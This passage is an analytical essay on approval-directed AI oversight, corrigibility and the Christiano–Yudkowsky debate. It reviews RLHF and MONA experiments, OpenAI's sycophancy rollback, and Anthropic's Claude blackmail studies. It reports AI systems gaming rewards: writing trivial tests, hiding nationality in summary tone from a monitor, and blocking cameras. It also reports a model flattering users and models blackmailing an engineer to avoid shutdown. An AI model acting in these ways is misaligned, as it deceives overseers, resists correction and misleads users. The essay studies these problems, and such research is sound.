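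Giving the judge even a modest advantage would take a lot of resources if the judge had to examine everything, so Christiano's solution was to judge about 1 percent of cases. Suppose producing 100 plans for a burrito takes 100 units of resources, or 1 unit per plan. If a judge uses 50 units to examine one of those plans, the total is 150, which is 50 percent more than with no judge. Examining all 100 plans this way would bring the total to 5,100.

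In general, if the judge examines a fraction *p* of cases and uses *k* times the producer's resources on each, then

$$\text{added cost} = p \times k = 0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$$

as a share of the producer's own cost. Checking one case in 1,000 would cut the extra cost to 5 percent, or would pay for a judge with 500 times the producer's resources at the original 50 percent. But the producer would have fewer verdicts to learn from, only 1,000 for every million plans.

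As with the pseudo-genie's random checks, a rare fatal plan would probably go unexamined. So the judge protects people mainly by training the producer not to propose such plans, rather than by catching them.

Extra resources also don't automatically make a judge harder to fool, because a person with 50 times the computing power still has to know what to look for.

### Thoughts the judge never has

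Christiano identified the main gap in his argument. The argument would work if the judge were *epistemically efficient* relative to the producer, meaning that the producer can't find any predictable error in her estimates. An ordinary investor is in roughly the producer's position with the stock market, knowing that many prices are wrong but not which ones are too high.

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, stated the condition more formally five days after his comment. Let U(y) be the true value of an output *y*, and let B(y) be the judge's rating of it. The judge is efficient relative to producer A if, for every output,

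$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

where the expectations are the producer's own. When this holds, the output that the producer expects to get the highest rating is also the one it expects to be best.

Suppose an ordinary burrito is worth 0.8 and the judge rates it 0.8. The producer is considering a new preservative that it believes has a 90 percent chance of being poisonous. A burrito with the preservative would be worth 0.9 if the preservative were safe and 0 if it weren't, so the producer expects that burrito to be worth 0.09. If the possibility of poison never occurs to the judge, she rates that burrito 0.9. A producer that wants a high rating then makes the burrito that it thinks is probably poisonous.

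The judge may be smarter than the producer overall and still make this mistake, because the producer may have thought of something she didn't. Christiano compared this to a contest between offense and defense, in which the judge has to consider every important flaw but the producer needs only one that she misses.

Taylor's examples show how large the producer's advantage can be. In one, the judge wants some squares filled in correctly in a Sudoku that has many solutions. The producer solves the whole puzzle and gives her part of its solution. The judge can find solutions of her own, but most won't match the part she received, so she can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution.

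In another example, the judge wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If she can't detect the messages, she has to give every picture the same score, so the producer gains nothing by leaving them out.

Cryptography provides an even starker case. A *one-way function* is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the judge wants strings made by putting 111 in front of some number *x* and applying such a function to the result. The producer can pick an *x* and compute a suitable string almost immediately, but the judge sees only the string. If *x* is 100 random bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, and a judge who checked a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years to check them all. With 50 times the resources, she would still need about 800 million years.

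But if the judge can see the producer's calculation, she can see *x* and check the string immediately. Christiano mainly hoped that the judge could similarly examine the producer's computation and the training that produced it, then change the training to make the computation easier to understand. Taylor pointed out that this requires the judge to know something about how the producer's mind works, and thought a solution that needs only weak assumptions about that would be better.

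Christiano also wanted the judge to evaluate each step of a plan before the producer carries it out. This protects her from the consequences of a bad step, but not from the effects of reading the plan. He acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system that seeks high ratings may produce proposals that distort a person's judgement when she reads them. Some researchers considered this reason enough to reject the approach.

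Christiano concluded that just asking the judge to rate the burrito wouldn't work. He expected that people could find some strategy that lets her win, but he called finding one the biggest open problem for his approach at the time. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included this problem in MIRI's 2016 research agenda alongside several of the genie's safeguards, so the agenda covered both approaches.

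The problem has been hard to solve. Five years later, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered an AI that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose results look good on camera. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The AI's predictive model may contain information about the tampering, while the people watching see only happy humans on a screen. The judge would be much harder to fool if she could get that information out of the model.

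The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also looked for ways to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that a successful method would solve reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

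### What depends on closing the gap?

If somebody closes the gap, Christiano's argument is strong. A producer that seeks a high rating would have no reason to choose a plan it expects to be harmful, whether the harm comes from poison or from machines that keep spreading. The task would stay as bounded as the judge wanted, without a definition of impact or a conservative boundary around "burrito". Some dangers would remain. The judge and the producer might both be unaware of a poison, for instance, or the producer might learn something other than how to satisfy her and behave differently in cases she doesn't check.

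If the gap stays open, approval can restrain the producer only where the judge would recognize the harm. Searching harder for high ratings then makes the producer more likely to find something harmful that she mistakenly rates highly. This is a good reason to want mild optimization, which limits the search, and low impact, which might limit the damage when she is wrong.

Yudkowsky's genie may also need a good judge. Its conservative concepts would have to extend correctly to new cases, which is the version of the burrito problem that Christiano thought hopeless. A user who checks the genie's plans is also acting as a judge, and she may approve a dangerous plan because the danger doesn't occur to her.

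## How bad is a mistaken model of the human?

An act-based agent can go wrong because its judge misses a danger or because it misunderstands the judge. No model of a person will be exactly right. In the Arbital article that introduced the term "act-based", Christiano argued that most errors in the model would be harmless.

A vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't kill herself, and isn't currently trying to achieve anything that her death would serve. So an approval-directed agent, an imitation learner and a narrow value learner would all avoid killing her, even with a poor model of what she wants. They can infer from the same crude knowledge that she likes to be asked and doesn't like to be manipulated.

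Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape in which a huge crater surrounds the right one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater asks the user what to do and doesn't tamper with her answer, so over time her corrections lead it to the right interpretation. For example, the agent may wrongly believe that she would swap her garden for a parking space. Because it also believes that she would want to be consulted, it asks, and she says no. A sovereign with the same wrong belief has no such reason to ask, and it may have a reason to stop her from interfering.

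Christiano expected AI systems to make many mistakes about people. But the disasters he and Yudkowsky feared came from machines intelligently pursuing alien goals, and he didn't see how misjudging what someone wants would produce such a machine. He thought that as long as the AI understood that human values are whatever humans want, a mistake would lead it to do something slightly wrong for a while, much like a mistake about any other part of its job. He asked Yudkowsky whether losing control of machines was really much subtler than dying, and so harder for an AI to recognize as something people would reject. It probably is somewhat subtler, since people can lose control through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

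### A simple rule with the wrong settings

Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's objection in a comment under the article. A system that predicts people will look for general rules, and it might learn that people do, and approve of, whatever maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). To apply this rule to a particular woman, the system has to estimate what she values, what she believes before seeing any evidence, and how she reasons about the consequences of her choices. If it gets any of these wrong, it may predict that she would approve of an action that kills her, because that action scores highest by the standards the system attributes to her.

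For example, a predictor might watch a woman accept good bets and refuse bad ones for years, always for ordinary stakes, and conclude that she maximizes her expected winnings. Then a stranger asks for her savings of $50,000 and promises to pay her back a quadrillion dollars. She thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest. The expected payment is

$$10^{15} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{6}$$

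or a million dollars, so the rule predicts that she will hand over her savings. Almost anyone would refuse, but nothing in the predictor's data contradicts the rule.

Christiano wrote that he was "not impressed by this objection". The prediction that somebody would approve of her own death is objectively bad, and to a human it looks comically bad. The seriousness of the problem depends on how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. A predictor that also considers the rule "she ignores wild promises from strangers" has two rules that fit the data but disagree about this case, which is a good reason to ask her. Christiano recognized that the mistake might look obvious to us only because we are humans predicting other humans.

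The stranger's offer is a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky counted resistance to such offers among his "reflectively consistent degrees of freedom", so an AI that lacked it wouldn't gain it by becoming more intelligent. An AI that pays strangers who make wild promises will judge that policy by its expected payoff, and will therefore approve of it.

This worry applies less to a predictor than to an agent acting on its own values. The predictor has to work out whether *she* would pay, not whether paying is wise, and her past behavior is evidence about that. Its own settings matter mainly when that evidence is lacking. Christiano's approach requires the predictor to recognize those cases, and Yudkowsky didn't trust it to.

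Yudkowsky's comparison with a space shuttle and its O-rings explains why he wouldn't settle for a predictor that is usually right. You could add a clever system to catch faults, but it would have to survive the same forces as the rest of the shuttle. In Christiano's design, that system is the user's corrections. A mistake about the user's garden is harmless because she can correct it, but a mistake about when to consult her, or about what counts as manipulating her, damages her ability to make corrections. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky gave different odds of disaster because they disagreed about how competent people are, how fast AI will improve, and what the safety problem is like.

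### Sampling and searching

Ryan Carey distinguishes between drawing actions from the human range and optimizing. This suggests that how much harm an error in the model of the human does depends on how the agent uses the model. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find the actions the model is most wrong about.

Suppose a model rates the overseer's opinion of nearly every action correctly, but gives one disastrous action in a million a rating far above all the others. An agent that picks one action at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a disastrous one. Another agent examines ten million random actions and takes the one with the highest rating. The probability that it finds at least one disastrous action, and therefore takes one, is

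$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^{7}} \approx 0.99995$$

Both agents use the same model, with the same rate of error.

A commenter on Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a later post that develops the robustness argument, suggested tracking how hard an agent has searched. Statisticians demand stronger evidence when they test many hypotheses on the same data, because some will look good by luck. An agent that expected some of its ratings to be too high could similarly consider fewer alternatives.

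Christiano's robustness argument does well on Carey's test when the agent imitates people. It does less well when the agent looks for the action with the highest predicted approval. In that case it isn't enough for the model to know that people generally object to being killed. The model must also not be badly wrong about the one action, out of millions, that it rates most highly. Some people hope that an approval-directed agent would avoid such a search because its overseer would disapprove of searching that way. IssaRice quotes the obvious reply, which is that until somebody specifies what the agent will calculate instead, it may end up maximizing after all. (A quantilizer is one specific answer, though it needs a trusted range of actions to start from.)

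However, Yudkowsky's objection shows that Carey's distinction isn't quite enough to make imitation safe. If the model represents people as maximizers of some utility function, the search takes place inside the model, and an agent that samples from the model's predictions will produce extreme actions without doing any searching of its own. So safe imitation requires both sampling and a model that matches the real range of human actions.

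Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator would learn the real range of human behavior. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person.

Cohen and Hutter try to refute an argument close to Yudkowsky's objection, which they trace to Krueger (2019). The argument is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and then seize the world's resources to make sure of X. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and a model in which people behave like perfect optimizers in a few special situations is more complicated than one in which they always behave like people. Nobody has ever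 behaved like a perfect optimizer in this sense, since even a person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from one who conquers the world to be sure of getting it right.

They also consider Yudkowsky's more recent argument that an imitator must contain something that can plan, since people plan, and that controlling humans would be useful to the planning part. They answer that this part only calculates what a person would plan. Working out which emails would get a factory built, for example, does not send them.

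This seems a good answer to the claim that imitators will naturally learn that people are ruthless maximizers. It helps less with the example of the stranger and the savings, where a wrong rule can match everything the woman has done so far. Their argument also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people well, so it doesn't address how much goes wrong if the imitation is only fairly good.

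### How good does the copy have to be?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018. By then Christiano had a plan called *capability amplification*, in which many copies of a weak but well-behaved agent work together on a problem that none of them could solve alone. Engineers then train a new agent to imitate the whole group, copies of the new agent form the next group, and so on. An error in one round can become part of what the next agent learns to imitate.

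Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the plan, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of imitating a human exactly, because he thought it would avoid a general problem with training. If you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, you can easily test whether the program works. It is much harder to test that it does *only* that, and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An exact copy of a decent programmer would avoid this problem because the programmer wouldn't add a hidden transmitter.

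He then asked how quickly this protection would fade as the copy became less exact. A copy identical to Christiano except for being five IQ points dumber is probably still safe. A copy that merely passes for human in conversation offers no protection against anything a human can't detect, including many lethal possibilities. You could call both copies "nearly human", and in the earlier argument about vague models, neither man had separated errors that make an agent slightly less able from errors that leave room for hidden aims.

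Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an imitation that made only the harmless kind of error. He thought imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, is easier than building one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So an AI that could imitate people this well would probably already be dangerously intelligent, and its makers would need a way to ensure that it was imitating honestly.

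Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected his imitations to "mess up all over the place" but hoped to train them never to search for ways to do harm. For this he needed a smarter overseer who could look into the agent's thinking and recognize harmful side effects, and ways to find the situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could show either of these to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. Earlier he had argued that even a vague understanding of people goes a long way, but by 2018 his optimism depended on solving these two hard problems.

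They also disagreed about whether a system made of well-behaved agents would itself behave well. Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even though the man didn't, in which case the man wouldn't control what the room ordered at a restaurant. Likewise, thousands of kind clerks might each carry out one step of a plan that none of them understood, and their kindness would have no effect on the plan.

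Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could jointly carry out a harmful search. But he argued that harmful aims come from specific optimization pressures, which he intended to keep out of every round. He hoped that he and Yudkowsky could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, and then run the experiments.

### A ravine or a balance beam?

Small errors could add up if each AI passes them to the next. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible AI would work to remove them. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of human values tends to persist. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows that she would want it to understand them better. Christiano therefore expected such systems to correct a slip before it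 became fatal, and he called the range of safe starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

He thought an act-based agent would be in this basin because people have preferences about corrigibility too. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent switches off simply because that is what she prefers. He contrasted this with an agent that shares her long-term values and lets her correct it only because doing so serves those values. If that agent's values differ even slightly from hers, the two become adversaries and the agent is no longer corrigible.

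*Corrigibility* also addresses the objection that human preferences are obvious only to humans. It is easier to recognize that a described plan misleads someone than to invent a clever deception, so an AI that can invent the deception should be able to predict that the overseer would object. Christiano added that his argument mostly covered situations like those in training. For unfamiliar situations, he looked to adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make the system misbehave.

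Some later writers doubted the basin because an AI can drift away from corrigibility in many ways, and something has to correct each one. If there were 50 independent ways to drift, and each had a 98 percent chance of being corrected, the chance that all of them would be corrected would be only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A defender replied that the 50 cases aren't independent, since the same argument (the overseer would want the drift corrected) applies to every one. If that argument is sound, adding more ways to drift hardly changes the chance of correcting them all. Christiano's basin depends on one mechanism that works or fails as a whole, unlike Yudkowsky's shuttle, which has many parts that can fail separately.

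(*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values might have a similar basin. If so, more ambitious designs could also recover from small errors, and act-based agents would lose some of their advantage.)

Max Harms (2024), a researcher at MIRI, argued in *0. CAST* that training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences won't automatically make it corrigible. He explained in a companion essay that when you send a robot to fetch coffee, you mostly want coffee. Being able to correct the robot is only one of your preferences, so the robot may sacrifice it for the others. If it expects to lose 5 points of your approval by refusing to switch off, and to gain 50 by staying on and curing cancer, it will refuse even though it predicts your objection perfectly.

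Christiano could reply that if you would be unhappy with that trade, the robot has misjudged your preferences. But Harms pointed out that early systems will learn stand-ins for your preferences, such as spoken praise or body language, and he saw no reason why a robot adding these up should favor corrigibility. People also like some deceptions, such as flattery. Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's *only* goal, so that it has nothing to trade corrigibility for. He thought this was quite possible to train, noting that engineers could easily train a machine to drive in circles, even though that too is useless for nearly every other purpose.

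### Testing the ship in a lake

Harms at first kept Christiano's idea of a basin and hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers make it fully corrigible. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was too optimistic. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) imagined someone building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only in a lake. The builder soon fixes every leak that appears in the lake, and further tests there reveal nothing new. To fix the remaining problems, the builder needs a theory of how storms and rust damage a ship.

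Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. They can train away any bad behavior they notice, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test. One of his examples is a mind that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. If its picture of the overseer stays crude while its own intelligence grows, it will win arguments against her more and more easily. If the picture is very detailed, the mind knows her blind spots and can pursue things that she would reject on reflection but won't notice. So a better model of the human doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, which is a problem for Christiano's expectation that smarter agents would make fewer dangerous mistakes about their overseers.

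A commenter asked why the AI couldn't report a problem as it began to develop. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change was gradual, but expected many changes to be sudden. Another commenter said that people who lose their religious faith often doubt for a long time first, and Gillen thought this was a decent analogy. He still considered this way of building AGI nearly certain to fail. His estimate came from imagining hidden flaws in several possible designs, and he acknowledged that this method can exaggerate the risk.

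Harms added that an AI may *behave* almost corrigibly while its design is very different from a truly corrigible AI's. Fixing the last few faults could then require an almost entirely new system, which might not be in the basin. He still thought corrigibility was a better target than human values.

Joe Carlsmith is less pessimistic about imperfect motives. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), he grants that an AI's behavior in new situations is harder to predict if its motives are less like ours. But he considers this a different problem from the one at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. He is also somewhat reassured by how well today's systems already handle unfamiliar inputs.

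Steven Byrnes (2026) doesn't believe amplification would work, but he defends the older idea of approval-direction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could trick the real Hugh into praising him, but as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can judge its plans by an internal model of another person, and that the model can discourage it from deceiving that person.

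Alex's imagined Hugh may be quite unlike the real one, though. Byrnes says he can't yet solve two problems with an AI's learned stand-in for its supervisor. The stand-in may be inaccurate, and it may not understand the AI's plans well enough to judge them. A commenter saw no way to correct an imagined person whose approval had drifted away from what was good. In Christiano's basin of attraction, the real user makes the corrections, so the agent has to keep consulting her even when its model of her already approves.

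## What have systems trained on human approval shown?

Christiano had little evidence when he called the difficulty of learning restraint an empirical question. In the thread under Yudkowsky's list, he gave the example of Finn's robot and its misplaced block, but said it didn't show the full difficulty. Researchers have since trained far more capable systems on human judgements, and several of their experiments bear directly on the argument. In most of these experiments, people could check afterwards what the system had done, which may not be possible with a machine much cleverer than its overseers.

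### Judging short clips

A year after the Arbital thread, Christiano tested how much human judgement an agent needs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games that never saw the score. A person watched two clips of the agent at a time, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of play, and the agent learned to collect as much of this predicted reward as it could. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the network's estimate of the chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

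$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

so a lead of one point gives a probability of about 73 percent. (The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which pulls the figure slightly closer to 50.)

People spent at most about five hours on a task and gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to define in a formula.

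So Christiano was right that training could require little human feedback. In 2016 he had suggested that a judge might examine about 1 percent of a system's output, and here that was enough. The backflip is weaker evidence about restraint, because anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. In the game Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

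In a side experiment more relevant to the debate, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program that knew the true score made the choices, so they were never wrong. But the reward network was trained only on early play, and as the agent improved, it reached situations that the network had learned nothing about. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

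The agent's endless rallies in Pong resemble Yudkowsky's ten barrels example, in which a predictor fits all its data and then fails on a new case. The problem eased when the judge kept checking the agent's current behavior, which was Christiano's remedy. That remedy works in Pong because an endless rally does no harm before the next comparison.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted systems to notice ambiguity, and the paper also tested a crude way of doing this. The researchers trained several reward networks and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than asking about random pairs. Disagreement among a few similar networks is evidently not a very good guide to where a system is uncertain.

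The method also didn't prevent the problem from Finn's laboratory, where a robot had fooled a classifier. OpenAI, which ran the project with DeepMind, reported that a robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that people wrongly thought it was holding the object.

These agents were not quite act-based, though, because they learned to maximize the *sum* of predicted rewards over time. Training therefore reinforced a move that looked pointless if it led to a high rating later. If that rating came from a fooled judge, training also reinforced the move that set up the deception.

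### Approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when training stops doing this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared their target with Christiano's 2014 proposal. Their baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to the most reward over a whole task. At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, the two methods maximize different things:

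$$\underbrace{r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{r^I_i + r^A_i}_{\text{MONA}}$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. Training accounts for later effects only through this estimate, which she has to give without seeing what the step actually led to.

The researchers wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that takes two or more steps, none of which is enough by itself. They built three small settings where such a strategy was available. In each setting, they gave both methods the same rewards for the same steps, so the only difference was whether a later reward could influence an earlier choice.

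In the first setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. One of the problems was to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides. The model could cheat by testing only triangles with two equal sides, then submitting a program that always answers "True".

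Over ten training runs, the ordinary agents learned to cheat in this way. They wrote correct but very simple tests and passed them with programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the separate set. They also tried writing easy tests during training, but training didn't reinforce this because writing an easy test brought no immediate extra reward.

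The second setting was about hidden messages. A model read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time.

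The ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely flagged them. They had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year wanted to borrow $5,000. When she was Welsh, the summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The agent then used the tone to decide on the loan. The MONA agents scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect their decisions.

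This is the kind of gap that worried Christiano in 2016. The monitor had access to every word and still missed the message, just as Taylor's judge could miss one hidden in a picture of a cat. But the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide nationality in its tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information this way. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

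The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when the camera saw a box go in. As a hypothetical example, an agent that honestly pushes one box into the hole in 10 moves scores 0.90, while one that spends 40 moves blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole scores 1.60. In the experiment, an agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

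In this setting, the researchers also made the overseer worse by adding noise to her estimates. The agent then had to look further ahead for itself to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it performed well and didn't cheat. This supports Christiano's view that most errors in a model of the overseer are harmless, though random noise is much less harmful than a blind spot that always favors the same bad action.

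These are probably the best experimental results so far in favor of judging actions rather than outcomes. In all three settings the overseer failed to notice the cheating, yet the agent she supervised one step at a time didn't learn it. But Yudkowsky could fairly point out that the ordinary agents had received the same approval and cheated anyway. The MONA agents didn't learn to cheat because engineers had designed a limit into their training, as he would have wanted.

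### Where one-step approval runs out

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's estimate with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the outcome served as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, this time for the frozen copy to detect.

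So the overseer must approve of a step because it *seems* good to her, not because she has seen it work. This complicates Christiano's plan to strengthen overseers with help from other systems. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the agent will do. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Advisers therefore make an overseer safer only if they tell her what they know as well as what they expect to happen.

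One-step approval also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. An agent in the programming task could write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also still benefits from convincing the overseer that an action is good, even if it isn't. The researchers proved that, under their method, an agent has an incentive to influence its current state and ratings but not later ones, and a misleading explanation of an action affects the current ones.

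Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and none can do unacceptable harm. Christiano had proposed the same safeguard for agents that learn from examples. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the right step length for a strongly superhuman system is uncertain and may have to be very short.

How much performance MONA agents lose depends on how good the reward is. In the programming task there was no real loss, since they wrote better programs. The researchers also proved that if the overseer rates each action by how well an expert could do from there on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, whom a perfect imitator would only match. This is because the agent picks the best action available at every step, assuming the expert will take over afterwards.

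But when the reward is accurate, one-step approval can rule out good actions that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand. Christiano had accepted the same limit for his approval-directed chess player. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit for the systems of early 2025, whose developers could still catch most cheating by watching for it.

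These results may not carry over to the machines that Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing, for several reasons. The language models had only two steps in which to cheat, and the researchers had arranged for a particular way of cheating to be rewarded. In the programming task, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good for the training to improve much. In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary agents to collude and MONA agents to compete. The ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding, such as coding their spending limits into their opening bids, but none lasted, so there was no bad behavior for MONA to prevent.

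A more basic limitation is that short-sighted training removes a reward for planning ahead but not the ability to do it. A model that has picked up aims of its own from other parts of its training may pursue them over many steps, even if its only reward for each step is approval. Yudkowsky worried largely about such machines, and these experiments don't include one.

### The update that users liked

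Flattery is a trick that a system can carry out in a single step. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, OpenAI's widely used chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with people too readily. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and some other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

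OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

Christiano wanted agents to follow people's preferences on reflection, and a thumbs-up is about as far from those as a rating can be, so this episode does not plainly defeat learning from approval. OpenAI's first statement about it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The testers' unease was closer to the considered judgement that Christiano had in mind, and it was justified.

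The case does show how readily a developer will settle for the kind of approval that is easier to collect. Users supply huge numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings unprompted, while an expert's opinion is harder to get and, in this case, was vague. Christiano's proposal depends on somebody preferring the expert's judgment even when the user ratings look good in every test.

OpenAI corrected the mistake within a week. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version on the Monday, which took about a day. This is much as Christiano would have hoped for an error in what a system had learned about people. In his picture, though, the agent's own wish to be corrected helps bring the correction about. Here people outside the system did all the correcting, and they only had to restore an earlier version of a chatbot that had no way to stop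 them.

### Does restraint carry over to new situations?

Yudkowsky had warned about tests that resemble training too closely, and Anthropic's experience with its Claude models fits that warning fairly well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

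Nearly all of the safety training for those models had been reinforcement learning from human feedback on conversations, whereas the scenarios gave them tools and a job to do. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that nothing in the training had encouraged blackmail. The training hadn't covered this sort of situation, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. The models also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

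The researchers then compared several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results over three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
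| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those explained examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Thirty million tokens of correct behavior in situations very like the test helped surprisingly little. The researchers also tried choosing the examples with their *preference model*, the network that predicts human ratings during training, but this worked even less well. They think the network was poor at recognizing good behavior when an AI is acting and not just talking. A model trained to rate behavior can have the same gaps in its training as the agent it rates.

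Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained that way. An engineer who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the problem was solved, as Yudkowsky feared.

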